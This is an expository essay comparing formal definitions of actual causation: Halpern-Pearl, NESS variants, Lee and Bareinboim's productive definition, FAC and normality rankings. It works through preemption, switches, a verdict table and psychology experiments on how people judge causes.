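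The mistake comes from minimizing the number of variables in the cause. Because the thrusters are redundant, stopping the launch takes two changes to the thrusters but only one to the bird's position. Counting variables leaves out that only one of the bird's 1,001 positions would stop the launch. In general, the more backups the real causes have, the more this count favors any irrelevant variable with one value that would prevent the outcome.

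Alpha-0-sufficiency can rule out the bird as the sole cause. If we fix the bird at 200 and vary the thrusters, one of their four settings prevents the launch, so the bird fails if $\alpha_0$ is below 1/4. The thrusters pass if $\alpha_0$ is at least 1/1,001, but they then tie at a cost of 2 with two other pairs, $T_1$ with the bird and $T_2$ with the bird. For example, if $T_1$ fires and the bird is at 200, the rocket launches whatever $T_2$ does, and moving the bird to 500 would prevent the launch. The stated verdict is therefore one of three answers, and it requires a lower $\alpha_0$ than the mover grid does.

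Chuck and colleagues define a second condition, alpha-1-necessity, that could break this tie. It requires that at least a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the cause's possible values would have changed the outcome, instead of just one value. They say they didn't need it to get accurate results, but for the rocket it works better than alpha-0-sufficiency. Only 1 in 1,001 of the bird's positions prevents the launch, and the fraction is the same for the bird paired with one thruster. For the two thrusters together, it is 1 in 4. Any $\alpha_1$ above 1/1,001 and up to 1/4 leaves the two thrusters as the only minimal cause.

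On the mover grid, an $\alpha_1$ above 1/3 and at most 1/2 also leaves only one of the eight solutions with cost 12, even without alpha-0-sufficiency. In that solution, the obstacle is the cause where it blocked the mover, and the mover is the cause everywhere else. This is arguably more natural than blaming both objects for a blocked move.

But these values are too high for AND. When both inputs are 0, the output changes only if both become 1, which is one of four settings. If $\alpha_1$ is above 1/4, the output has no cause in that state. Chuck and colleagues describe both conditions as rough measures of normality and plan to study them further.

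### Dependence on the number of positions

These thresholds are all fractions of a variable's possible values, so adding values irrelevant to the event can change the cause. Suppose we set $\alpha_0$ to 0.1, or 10%. On the mover grid, with the mover at 0 and the obstacle at 2, one of three obstacle positions (about 33%) would have stopped the mover. The mover alone therefore does not qualify as the cause, which also includes the harmless obstacle. In the example with 1,001 positions, with the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200, only one obstacle position (about 0.1%) would have stopped the block, so the cause is the pusher alone.

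In both cases something moved forward unhindered, and exactly one obstacle position would have stopped it. The verdicts differ only because the obstacle had more possible positions in one case than in the other. If we extend the mover grid by adding obstacle positions farther away, the harmless obstacle remains part of the cause with nine positions (1/9 is about 0.11) but not with ten, even though the tenth position is at the other end of the grid from the move.

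One could defend this behavior of FAC by arguing that an obstacle in a large room is less likely to be in the way. This argument assumes that every position is equally likely, as Chuck and colleagues also assume for their cost. They suggest that future work weight states by likelihood. If we also weighted the positions in alpha-0-sufficiency, adding a cell that the obstacle almost never occupies would hardly change the fraction. The verdict would then depend on a probability distribution over states, which neither the equations nor the observed state provides.

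## Preemption and switches: where the verdicts split

Suzy's throw preempted Billy's, which was a backup. A switch only decides the route to an outcome that would have occurred either way. If a signalman sends a train down the left track and both tracks lead to the station, he doesn't seem to have caused its arrival. Preemption and switching can have nearly the same equations, and most definitions get only one of them right.

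### Dependence and production

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that causation covers two distinct relations. One is dependence, where the outcome would have been different without the cause. The other is production, where the cause influences the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering didn't depend on it. Dependence can also hold where production is doubtful. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have stopped a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The target would have survived without the fighter, but the fighter never touched the bomber or the target.

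Lee and Bareinboim use an electrical switch to bring out the difference. The switch $S$ sends current through one of two circuits, and a light $Y$ is on if either circuit is live:

$$C_1 = S, \qquad C_2 = \neg S, \qquad Y = C_1 \vee C_2.$$

With $S = 1$, the first circuit is live, the second is dead and the light is on. With $S = 0$, the light would have been on too.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the switch is a cause. If we hold $C_2$ at its actual value of 0 and set $S$ to 0, neither circuit carries current and the light is off. As in Shock C, the verdict relies on a combination that no position of the switch can produce.

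Lee and Bareinboim describe the switch as having this conditional kind of dependence without production. The lack of production is debatable, because a chain runs from the switch through the first circuit to the light. The switch seems to be disqualified because its other position would also have turned on the light, by another route.

If we treat Billy's throw as background, the rock-throwing equations differ from the switch equations in only one way. Billy's hit depends on whether Suzy's rock hit ($BH = \neg SH$), whereas the second circuit depends on the switch and not on the first circuit. Since $SH$ always equals $ST$ unless someone intervenes on $SH$, this is a small difference to base opposite verdicts on.

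### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Several rivals to the Halpern-Pearl definitions start from production. They build on the NESS test, named by the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Beckers notes that Pearl also began from this idea, but that the Halpern-Pearl definitions developed without it. He also proves that one of his twelve formal versions of the idea is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition.

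The relevant version of NESS considers one equation at a time. $X = x$ directly NESS-causes $Y = y$ if some set of other actual events, together with $X = x$, guarantees $Y = y$ whatever values the remaining variables take, but does not guarantee it without $X = x$. An event NESS-causes an outcome if a chain of direct NESS-causes links them.

Suzy's throw passes because it guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees the shattering. Billy's throw fails because his rock didn't hit the bottle, and its failure to hit didn't contribute to the shattering. But the switch also passes, because $S = 1$ guarantees $C_1 = 1$, which guarantees $Y = 1$.

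In 2018, Beckers and Joost Vennekens added an asymmetry requirement: a cause must have some alternative that would not NESS-cause the same outcome. Lee and Bareinboim test Beckers's 2021 restatement of this definition. It correctly rejects the switch as a cause, because $S = 0$ would have produced the light through the second circuit.

It also rules out Suzy's throw as a cause. If she hadn't thrown, her rock wouldn't have hit the bottle. That absence and Billy's throw would together have guaranteed that his rock hit, while his throw without the absence would not have. His hit would then have shattered the bottle. So a NESS chain runs from Suzy's not throwing to the shattering, and her throw fails the asymmetry requirement. The test treats the absence of a hit by her rock like any other event in the chain.

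Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS), also from 2021, relaxes the requirement so that the alternative only has to fail along the path the actual cause took. Suzy's path runs from $ST$ through $SH$ to $BS$. If she doesn't throw, $SH = 0$ doesn't help shatter the bottle, and Billy's rock takes a different path, so her throw is a cause again. By the same reasoning, however, the switch also counts as a cause, because its path runs through $C_1$, and $C_1 = 0$ doesn't help turn on the light.

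CNESS does reject a switch if both routes run through the same variables. In Shock C, A's move to the right led B to move right, and the matching positions gave C a shock. If A had stayed on the left, B would have stayed there too, and the matching positions would have guaranteed the shock along the same path. CNESS therefore does not count A's move as a cause.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we should care what would have happened if we ignored a backup that really existed, because we are often unsure of the model and have only adopted the simplest one that fits the data. Removing an arrow from the model makes it compatible with more possible data, so models with fewer arrows remain plausible, though less so the more we remove.

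An event is then a cause if the outcome depends on it in some permitted simplification. Roughly, a simplification can remove an arrow from one variable to another if the first variable can then no longer influence the second by any route. The removal must also preserve every dependence that held in the actual case and create as few new ones as possible.

In the rock-throwing model, we can remove the arrow from $BH$ to $BS$. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but if it doesn't hit, the simplified model allows either outcome. Without her throw, the bottle might have stayed whole, so her throw is a cause. Lee and Bareinboim show that the switch also counts as a cause. If we remove the arrow from $C_2$ to $Y$, the light might have been off if the switch had been in its other position.

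They call this a misclassification, but Beckers may not need to accept that. He chose to derive his definition from what claims about causes contribute to communicating and learning causal models, rather than start from test cases that a definition should get right. To persuade him, a critic would have to show that counting switches as causes makes the concept less useful for that purpose.

### Productive actual causation

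Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, published in May 2026, combines dependence and production. $X = x$ is a cause of $Y = y$ if there are an alternative value $x'$ and a witness set $W$ with values $w'$ that meet three conditions:

1. *Dependence.* Setting $X$ to $x'$ and $W$ to $w'$ prevents the outcome, and $\{X\} \cup W$ passes the joint minimality test. As before, $W$ may contain only variables that the change to $X$ would not affect.
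2. *Production.* There is a path from $X$ to $Y$, outside $W$, on which every intermediate variable changes its value under these settings and is itself a cause of $Y = y$.
3. *Asymmetry.* In the model with $X$ fixed at $x'$, the event $X = x'$ does not meet the dependence and production conditions for the same outcome.

The restriction on $W$ is enough to rule out the two-circuit switch as a cause. Setting $S$ to 0 changes both circuits, so we can't hold either one fixed, and the light stays on.

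For Suzy's throw, the only variable we can put in $W$ is $BT$. The bottle stays whole if neither child throws, but removing just one throw doesn't save it. Her hit changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause. Asymmetry also holds, because the shattering never depends on Suzy not throwing. If we start from the case in which she doesn't throw and make her throw, the bottle shatters whatever Billy does.

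Billy's throw meets the dependence condition if we suppose Suzy's rock missed. But it fails the production condition because the only path from his throw runs through $BH$, which stays at 0.

As written, the production condition requires each intermediate variable to pass with the same witness set as $X$. Lee and Bareinboim can't intend this. In one of their examples, a captain orders two riflemen to shoot a prisoner, and either shot would kill him. The captain's order is a but-for cause and needs no witness, but one rifleman's shot is a cause only if we suppose that the other didn't shoot. Lee and Bareinboim use a different witness set for the shot and conclude that the order was a cause. The calculations below also allow different witness sets.

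Asymmetry matters for switches that choose between two independent inputs:

$$Y = (X \wedge Z) \vee (\neg X \wedge Q),$$

with $X$, $Z$ and $Q$ all equal to 1. Setting $X$ and $Q$ to 0 prevents the outcome, and neither change is enough alone, so $X = 1$ meets the dependence condition. But if $X$ had been 0, that would have met it too, because setting $X$ to 1 and $Z$ to 0 would then have prevented the outcome. $X = 1$ therefore fails asymmetry and is not a cause.

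Lee and Bareinboim's definition also handles a puzzle of Hall's, in which a neuron starts a process that would stop a second neuron from firing, but also blocks that process. The 2015 definition counts the first neuron as a cause of the second's firing, because we can hold the process fixed while removing the block. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition we can't, because the process depends on the first neuron.

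Production in this sense requires much less than a transfer of force or energy. The fighter pilot counts as a cause of the target's destruction because the interceptor's absence is a link in the chain. The missing hit was likewise a link in the chain that ruled out Suzy's throw as a cause under the 2018 definition.

### The case they concede

Lee and Bareinboim compare the definitions on switches, preemption and overdetermination. Only theirs gives what they consider the correct verdict on all three. They say it is, to their knowledge, the first definition based on structural causal models to correctly classify every canonical case on which the earlier definitions disagree.

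An appendix weakens this claim. Suppose Billy is ready to throw but sees Suzy throw and therefore doesn't. This is early preemption, and its equations include

$$BT = R \wedge \neg ST,$$

where $R$ is Billy's readiness and belongs to the background. Setting $ST$ to 0 now changes every other variable, so the witness set has to be empty. Billy throws, the bottle shatters anyway, and Suzy's throw is not a cause.

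That is hard to accept when Suzy threw the only rock. Lee and Bareinboim reply that this model has the structure of a switch. But the earlier definitions also disagree about early preemption. Suzy's throw is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, since we can hold Billy's throw at 0. It is also a cause under CNESS, but not under the 2018 definition. So the claim to have classified every such case correctly depends on treating this one as a switch.

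One way to recover the usual verdict, that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, is to let the outcome $Y$ record whose rock broke it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. That is a different outcome, so her throw passes the but-for test. But if $Y$ recorded which circuit lit the light, the same change would make the electrical switch a cause.

The other repair uses the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks a causal chain. The modeler marks Billy's decision as voluntary, cuts the influences on it and fixes it at what he actually did, which was not to throw. The bottle then survives unless Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. But if an automatic launcher with a motion sensor replaced Billy, there would be no voluntary decision to fix, and her throw would not count as a cause even though the equations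 would be the same.

Lee and Bareinboim also argue that a coarse model of ordinary preemption is a switch. Let $X$ be the preempting cause and $B$ the backup:

$$Y = X \vee (B \wedge \neg X).$$

With $B = 1$, this reduces to $X \vee \neg X$, which is always true. They conclude that any definition that rejects switches as causes must also reject $X$ here, and that only a more detailed model can distinguish preemption from switching.

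This is right if $B$ is a fixed background condition. If $B$ is a variable in the model, their conditions give a different result. Changing $X$ doesn't affect $B$, so $B$ can be in the witness set. Setting both $X$ and $B$ to 0 prevents the outcome, neither change is enough alone, and asymmetry holds, so $X$ is a cause. $B$ is also a cause, because the formula is logically equivalent to $X \vee B$. The coarse model is therefore either a switch or a case of overdetermination, depending on whether the modeler treats the backup $B$ as a background condition or a variable.

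Similarly, Suzy's throw becomes a cause in early preemption if Billy's readiness is a variable in the model. The electrical switch also becomes a cause if we add a variable $P_2$ for whether the second circuit has power, with $C_2 = P_2 \wedge \neg S$ and $P_2 = 1$. Setting $S$ and $P_2$ to 0 then turns off the light. If we also add $P_1$ for the first circuit's power, the switch fails asymmetry and stops being a cause. Neither addition changes what happened or what flipping the switch would have done.

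Halpern showed that verdicts under the Halpern-Pearl definitions can alternate endlessly as more variables are added to a model. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the verdicts in his example don't alternate this way under their definition, but their proof relies on a direct link between the cause and the outcome, and the two-circuit switch has no such link.

The verdict on ordinary rock-throwing is more stable. If we add a variable for Suzy's aim, her throw is still a cause, because Billy's hit depends on whether her rock hits, not on whether she threw. The definition captures a real difference between preemption and switching, but only if the model represents both sides in similar detail.

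The definition is practical for small models. On random models with 20 variables, each with at most three direct inputs, Lee and Bareinboim's program ran in a median time of under a second. Their implementations of three older definitions exceeded a 10-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. The comparison with Halpern's 2015 definition is somewhat uneven, because that definition requires searching through joint causes, while Lee and Bareinboim's covers only single events.

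### The functional definitions

Meliou and colleagues' definition of functional cause has a safeguard like the restriction on $W$, because the support can include only other inputs, and changing one input never affects another. In the two-circuit model, the formula reduces to $S \vee \neg S$, so the switch is not a functional cause of the light. But the definition has no asymmetry condition, so a switch that chooses between the independent inputs $Z$ and $Q$ is a functional cause, with $Q$ as its support.

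FAC has neither safeguard, so we may hold the second circuit dead while flipping the switch. To find the lowest-cost solutions, we can consider only the states the equations can produce, as Chuck and colleagues do in their tables for rock-throwing and the railway. There are two, one for each position of the switch.

With $S = 1$, both $S$ and $C_1$ satisfy necessity alone. The light is on in both states, so invariance rules out neither. Each has a cost of 1, the minimum. The same applies to $S$ and $C_2$ in the other state, so four solutions tie. In two of them the switch is the cause when $S = 1$, and in the other two the first circuit is.

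With an empty witness set, alpha-0-sufficiency can't exclude the switch without also excluding Suzy's throw. If we fix $S$ at 1 and vary the two circuits freely, the light is off in one of four settings, so any $\alpha_0$ below 1/4 excludes the switch. If we fix Suzy's throw and vary the other three variables, neither rock hits in two of eight settings, so the same thresholds exclude her throw and leave only her hit. In the results that Chuck and colleagues report, however, her throw and her hit are both valid answers.

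In Shock C, A's move satisfies necessity if we hold B's switch in place, and B's move satisfies it with nothing held. Both have a cost of 1, so either can be the cause under FAC. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, B's move is a cause and A's isn't. This result doesn't require the extra variable for B's intentions that Meliou and colleagues needed.

Chuck and colleagues do report that FAC rejects a switch as a cause, but in a different model. In their railway example, $\mathit{Track}$ is 0 or 1 for the two tracks and 2 for a breakdown, and the train arrives unless $\mathit{Track} = 2$. The original example had no way for a breakdown to happen, so they added a variable $\mathit{Break}$ that sets $\mathit{Track}$ to 2. Without a breakdown, $\mathit{Track}$ copies the switch. In every solution, the cause of the arrival is either the absence of a breakdown or the value of $\mathit{Track}$,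 so the switch is never the cause.

Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same verdict on the switch in this model. Suppose we change the switch from 1 to 0. If we hold $\mathit{Break}$ at 0, the train takes the other track and arrives. If we hold $\mathit{Track}$ at 1, it arrives on the original track. It also arrives if we hold both, so no witness set makes the arrival depend on the switch.

This result therefore comes from using a single variable for the track and doesn't require FAC's regions and costs. With only one variable, we can't send the train down a track while holding that track closed. The two-circuit model has a separate variable for each route. If we replaced $C_1$ and $C_2$ with one variable recording which circuit was live, the electrical switch would fail the necessity condition under both definitions.

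### A gang execution

Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, describe a gang whose leader orders the others to join him in a murder. They obey, everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. With $X$ for the leader, $G$ for one member and $D$ for the death,

$$G = X, \qquad D = X \vee G.$$

Without the leader, nobody would have shot, so he is a but-for cause of the death. If the member alone hadn't shot, the leader's shot would still have killed the victim, and holding the leader's action fixed doesn't change that. The two can't be a joint cause either, because the leader is already a cause alone. So the member isn't part of any cause under the 2015 definition.

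Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable". They argue that any theory with this result should be rejected unless some plausible general principle separates responsibility from causation. The result is the same if the order only makes obedience probable, because the member is not a cause whether or not he obeys, so the probability that his action is a cause is zero. However, they accept the same verdict for a machine. If $X$ is a component stuck at 1, replacing it fixes the fault, and it makes sense to call it the root cause.

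Chuck and colleagues also find that only the leader is a cause under FAC, and say this agrees with Rosenberg and Glymour's conclusions. But Rosenberg and Glymour consider that verdict a reason to reject Halpern's theory.

A defender of the 2015 definition could reply that the model combines the leader's order and his shot in one variable. If we separate them, the order is still a but-for cause, but the shots together become a second cause, which includes the member's shot. This reply doesn't work for FAC, because the order alone has a cost of 1 and the shots together have a cost of 2, so the order is the only cause of the death in every lowest-cost solution.

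Lee and Bareinboim have the opposite intuition about an example with the same equations. A controller is on, a relay inverts its signal and so is off, and a device runs only if the controller is off and the relay is on. They think the relay's being off is not a cause of the device's being idle, and they count their definition's agreement with this in its favor. But if we rename "controller on" as "leader shoots", "relay off" as "member shoots" and "device idle" as "victim dies", this is the gang execution. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can match both intuitions.

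### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether the event at the top of each column is a cause under each definition. An asterisk marks a verdict calculated from the definition rather than published by the researchers cited above. "Jointly" means the event is a cause only together with another event. "Tied" means it is the cause in some lowest-cost FAC solutions but not in others. A dash means there is no published or calculated verdict, or the definition doesn't apply. In early preemption, Billy's readiness is in the background. The gang execution uses one variable for the leader.

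| Definition | Two-circuit switch | Suzy's throw | One of two sufficient causes | Suzy's throw, early preemption | A's move in Shock C | Railway switch | Gang member's shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes | No* | Yes* |
| Halpern, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Jointly | Yes* | Yes* | No* | No |
| NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Beckers-Vennekens, 2018 | No | No | Yes | No* | No* | No* | Yes* |
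| Counterfactual NESS, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No* | No* | Yes* |
| Structural simplification, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Productive actual causation, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No* | No* | No* |
| Functional cause (databases), 2009 | No* | Yes* | Yes* | No* | No | No* | – |
| FAC, 2024 | Tied* | Tied | Jointly | Tied* | Tied* | No | No |

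## Remote possibilities: which counterfactuals should count

Suppose someone forgets to water their flowers and the flowers die. The Queen of England could have watered them, and they would have lived if she had, so her failure to water them is a but-for cause of their death, as is everyone else's. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions count any single but-for cause as an actual cause, so no restriction on witness sets will exclude her failure.

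Chuck and colleagues compare the distant obstacle in their block-pushing example to the Queen. Each could have changed the outcome, but only in situations hardly anyone would take seriously. To exclude them, we need a rule for which alternatives are too remote to count.

### Ranking worlds by normality

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock add such a rule to the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition. They call an assignment of values to all the model's variables except the background ones a world, and rank worlds by how normal they are. They write $s \succeq s'$ when $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$, and $s \succ s'$ when $s$ is strictly more normal. Two worlds may be incomparable, for example if each is more normal than the other in one respect.

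The ranking enters the definition through the necessity condition. It is no longer enough that changing the candidate and the witness set prevents the outcome. The resulting world must also be at least as normal as the actual world $s_u$:

$$s_{X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w,\, u} \succeq s_u.$$

This follows the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they tend to undo something exceptional about it and leave the routine parts alone.

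One of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples is a version of the flower story. A homeowner is on vacation, the weather is hot, and her neighbor doesn't water her flowers. Let $H$ mean that it is hot, $W$ that the neighbor waters the flowers and $D$ that they die:

$$D = H \wedge \neg W.$$

If we write worlds as $(H, W, D)$, the actual world is $(1, 0, 1)$. The heat is a cause only if we may consider $(0, 0, 0)$, where the weather is cool. The neighbor's inaction is a cause only if we may consider $(1, 1, 0)$, where she waters the flowers.

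If the neighbor had no reason to water them, a natural ranking is

$$(0, 0, 0) \succ (1, 0, 1) \succ (1, 1, 0).$$

The heat is then a cause, but the neighbor's inaction is not, and neither is the Queen's. But if the neighbor promised to water the flowers, the world in which she waters them is at least as normal as the actual one, so her inaction becomes a cause even though the equations and the events are the same.

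Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade causes. They define a witness as a world that shows an event to be a cause, and they expect people to prefer the cause with the most normal witness. Even if the neighbor promised to water the flowers, the heat is a better cause than her failure to do so if cool weather would have been more normal than her watering them.

The ranking can also separate stories that have the same equations. For example, Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's unpoisoned coffee. The antidote counts as a cause of Victim's survival only if we may consider a world with poison and no antidote. If coffee typically contains neither, that world is less normal than the actual one because it has poison but more normal because it has no antidote. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern used an earlier version of the ranking to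 reach the same verdict in the harder variant, where someone adds poison only because the antidote is already there.

### Where the ranking comes from

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, themselves raise the objection that this approach may give the modeler too much freedom. Anyone who wants to deny that A caused B can rank the actual world above every world that would show that it did.

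Halpern and Hitchcock reply that modelers already have to make and defend such choices. Asked what caused a traffic accident, an engineer might build a model around the design of the road, and a sociologist one around the pub where the driver got drunk. The equations are objective once the variables are chosen, but the choice of variables isn't. A ranking can be criticized and defended in the same way, on grounds that include what usually happens, moral rules, institutional policies and how a device is meant to work. If a seat belt met the legal standard but broke in an extreme crash, a court would blame the circumstances and not the belt. They don't expect such considerations to always determine a single ranking.

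This is a good reply to the worry that rankings are arbitrary, but it doesn't help someone who has to write one down. In another of their examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. To explain why the other 99 doctors didn't cause Billy's continued illness, they rank 10,101 worlds, giving less normal worlds higher ranks. The world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, the actual world has rank 2, and a world in which some other doctor treats him has rank 3. A few rules about what doctors typically do generate all these ranks, but somebody has to know the rules. Chuck and colleagues object that ranking worlds this way is impractical in large or continuous environments, and that earlier work doesn't explain how to learn a ranking.

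It is also easy to make mistakes with normality rankings. In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 1 both to coffee with only poison and to coffee with only an antidote. They then say that Bodyguard's antidote is not a cause because the world with only poison is less normal than the actual one. But their ranks make the two worlds equally normal, so the antidote passes the normality test. The later version avoids this by making the worlds incomparable.

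Some norms can't be used to identify causes. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we couldn't apply the rule "don't cause problems" until we knew who had caused the problem.

### Counting states instead

FAC treats a possibility as remote if it makes up a small share of the states, so no one has to supply a ranking. Chuck and colleagues' chatbot example is a useful test because physical distance, a common shortcut for finding causes in robotics, plays no role in it.

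In that example, the bot repeats the user's number unless the engineer takes the one action in 1,000 that crashes the bot and makes it print 0. Suppose the user types 500, one of 1,000 possible numbers, and the engineer takes action 200, so the bot prints 500. The engineer is a but-for cause of this output, and FAC's cost does not rule out naming the engineer alone, as we can check by hand.

Each of the 1,000,000 states has a cost of at least 1, because the necessity condition excludes an empty cause. We can reach the minimum total of 1,000,000 by naming the engineer in the 1,000 states where the bot crashes and the user in the other 999,000. We can also move the observed state into the engineer's region. Necessity still holds because the engineer could have changed the output, and invariance holds as long as the region contains no other state with action 200. The total cost is the same either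 way, so the user and the engineer are tied.

Only 1 in every 1,001 of the tied lowest-cost solutions makes the engineer the cause in the observed state. Two states with action 200 and different user inputs have different outputs, so the engineer's region can contain at most one of them. It can therefore contain any one of the 1,000 states with action 200, or none, and only one of these 1,001 options makes the engineer the cause in the observed state. However, the definition has no rule for preferring the more common answer.

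Alpha-0-sufficiency does break the tie, if we use an empty witness set as before. With the user's number fixed at 500, one of the engineer's 1,000 actions would change the output (0.001). With the engineer's action fixed at 200, 999 of the user's 1,000 numbers would change it (0.999). Any $\alpha_0$ from 0.001 to just under 0.999 makes the user the only cause. If $\alpha_0$ is below 0.001, the cause is the user and the engineer together.

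This range includes every value that gives the endorsed solution on the mover grid (1/3 to just under 1/2).

### What a count leaves out

The verdict depends on how many options we list, as it did with the obstacle's positions on the mover grid. If we list only two for the engineer, "crash" and "don't crash", the fraction is 0.5. Any $\alpha_0$ that gives the endorsed solution on the mover grid is then too low to keep the engineer out of the cause.

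Weighting the options by likelihood, instead of counting them equally, would also fix this. If engineers crash the bot once in a thousand shifts, the weighted fraction is 0.001 under either description.

Weights can't represent duty, though. Suppose the engineer's job is to crash the bot whenever a user types something offensive. A user does so, the engineer takes action 200 instead, and the bot repeats the offensive input. The equations and the number of states are the same as before, so FAC with the threshold still identifies only the user as a cause. The engineer is left out because few of the possible actions would have stopped the bot, even though the engineer knew which action to take. Weighting by likelihood could make this worse, because a crash becomes less likely the more often engineers neglect this duty, which makes them easier to excuse.

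Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking treats this case like the neighbor's promise. If the engineer has a duty to crash the bot, the world where the engineer does so is at least as normal as the actual one, so the failure to act is a cause. Without that duty, that world is less normal than the actual one, so the failure is not a cause.

Chuck and colleagues say that FAC combines prescriptive and statistical ideas of normality, but none of its conditions refers to what anyone ought to do. This doesn't matter when a robot is learning which objects moved a block, since the obstacles have no duties, but it may matter a lot to a company investigating an offensive output, because duties may be the main thing the company wants to know about.

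The ranking also runs into trouble when duty and frequency conflict, since it covers both statistical and normative judgments, as Beckers and Vennekens note in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015). The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbor who has been asked to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, and whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that the neighbor would be just as morally culpable, but that people might see her inaction as less of a cause and partly blame the homeowner for choosing her.

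### Experiments on causal judgment

Psychologists have tested how much duty and frequency affect people's judgments about causes. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups usually take them. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

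Participants rated one of two statements from -3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and -1.2 for the same claim about the assistant. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. In a version where the professor was allowed to take pens, the averages were 3.0 and 3.53.

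Both people had to take a pen for the problem to occur, so they have the same role in the equations. The Halpern-Pearl definitions count both as causes, and FAC gives a tie between them. Only the ranking predicts that people will blame the professor more.

Likelihood weights can fix this for FAC in some cases, but not all. When two events are both necessary, an event passes the weighted alpha-0 test if the other event was likely enough. A low enough threshold can then leave the rarer event as the only cause, such as the match rather than the oxygen around it. But *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a study by Roxborough and Cumby in which the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors weren't allowed to but always did. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't. Weighted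 FAC would give the opposite answer, because the assistant's action was the unusual one.

Icard and colleagues propose a measure of causal strength based on how people might imagine alternatives. They assume that the probability $P(C)$ that someone imagines the candidate event $C$ happening increases with how normal $C$ is, both statistically and morally. If people imagine that $C$ didn't happen, they check whether the outcome would not have occurred. If they imagine that it did, they check whether the outcome would still have occurred if other conditions had varied. The strength of $C$ is the probability that the check succeeds.

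Suppose there is one other event, $A$, and both events happened. If both were needed for the outcome, the first check always succeeds, and the second succeeds with probability $P(A)$. If either was enough, the first check always fails and the second always succeeds. The strength of $C$ is therefore

$$1 - P(C) + P(C)P(A) \quad \text{(both needed)}, \qquad P(C) \quad \text{(either enough)}.$$

For example, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. If the number is 2, a high enough roll has a probability of 35/36, and the coin's strength is about 0.99. If the number is 11, Alex needs a 12, which has a probability of 1/36, and the coin's strength is only about 0.51. Kominsky and colleagues had already found in 2015 that people are less inclined to credit the coin when the roll Alex needs is unlikely.

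The second formula led to a new prediction that when either of two events is enough to produce an outcome, breaking a norm should make an event seem less of a cause. Icard and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one on moral or social norms and one on statistical norms. They reused earlier scenarios, such as a motion detector that goes off when Billy or Suzy enters a room, and asked about the event whose normality they had varied. They report that both experiments confirmed the prediction.

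Halpern and Hitchcock's grading doesn't predict this result. When either event alone is enough, both have the same witness, the world in which neither happened, so they get the same grade however abnormal one of them was. FAC doesn't predict the result either, because it treats the two events as a single joint cause and doesn't grade its parts.

Later studies mostly support the measure. When both events are needed, the first formula implies that breaking a norm increases an event's strength more if the other event also breaks one. If $P(C)$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the strength rises by 0.08 when $P(A)$ is 0.9, but by 0.72 when $P(A)$ is 0.1. Knobe and Icard found support for this pattern in a study with 1,008 participants. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) also reports a robust interaction, both for moral norms (1,000 participants)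 and for norms of proper functioning (3,000 participants).

*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* describes two experiments that varied the probabilities of both events in small steps. The experiments reproduced the main effects, including the new one from 2017. But when either event was enough for the outcome, people's ratings of one event also depended on the probability of the other, which the formula $P(C)$ doesn't allow for.

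A measure based on correlation would take into account how often the other event happens. If it nearly always happens, so does the outcome, and the candidate cause can make little difference. Chuck and colleagues say that research on correlations across counterfactual possibilities, including Quillien and Lucas (2023), is perhaps the closest to FAC. They present FAC as an extension of this work that adds regions of states and a minimal cost.

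Of the definitions compared here, Halpern and Hitchcock's fits the experiments best because it can represent duties, but it doesn't fit every experiment. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that this definition, the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition and an earlier theory of Hitchcock's all fail to match people's judgments on several variations of a simple scenario. The article proposes a repair for the two theories that use normality, based on the view that ordinary causal claims are closely tied to responsibility.

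Some philosophers would deny that a definition of causation should match these judgments. Lewis called it "invidious discrimination" to single out one cause among many, and offered no account of how people do it. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the underlying causal structure doesn't depend on norms, but they think claims about actual causes do. They cite an argument by Hitchcock and Knobe that the purpose of such claims is to identify what we should change to prevent the outcome next time. If that is right, a definition that can't distinguish the engineer on duty from a bystander leaves out information we need for that purpose.

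## Learning functional causes from data

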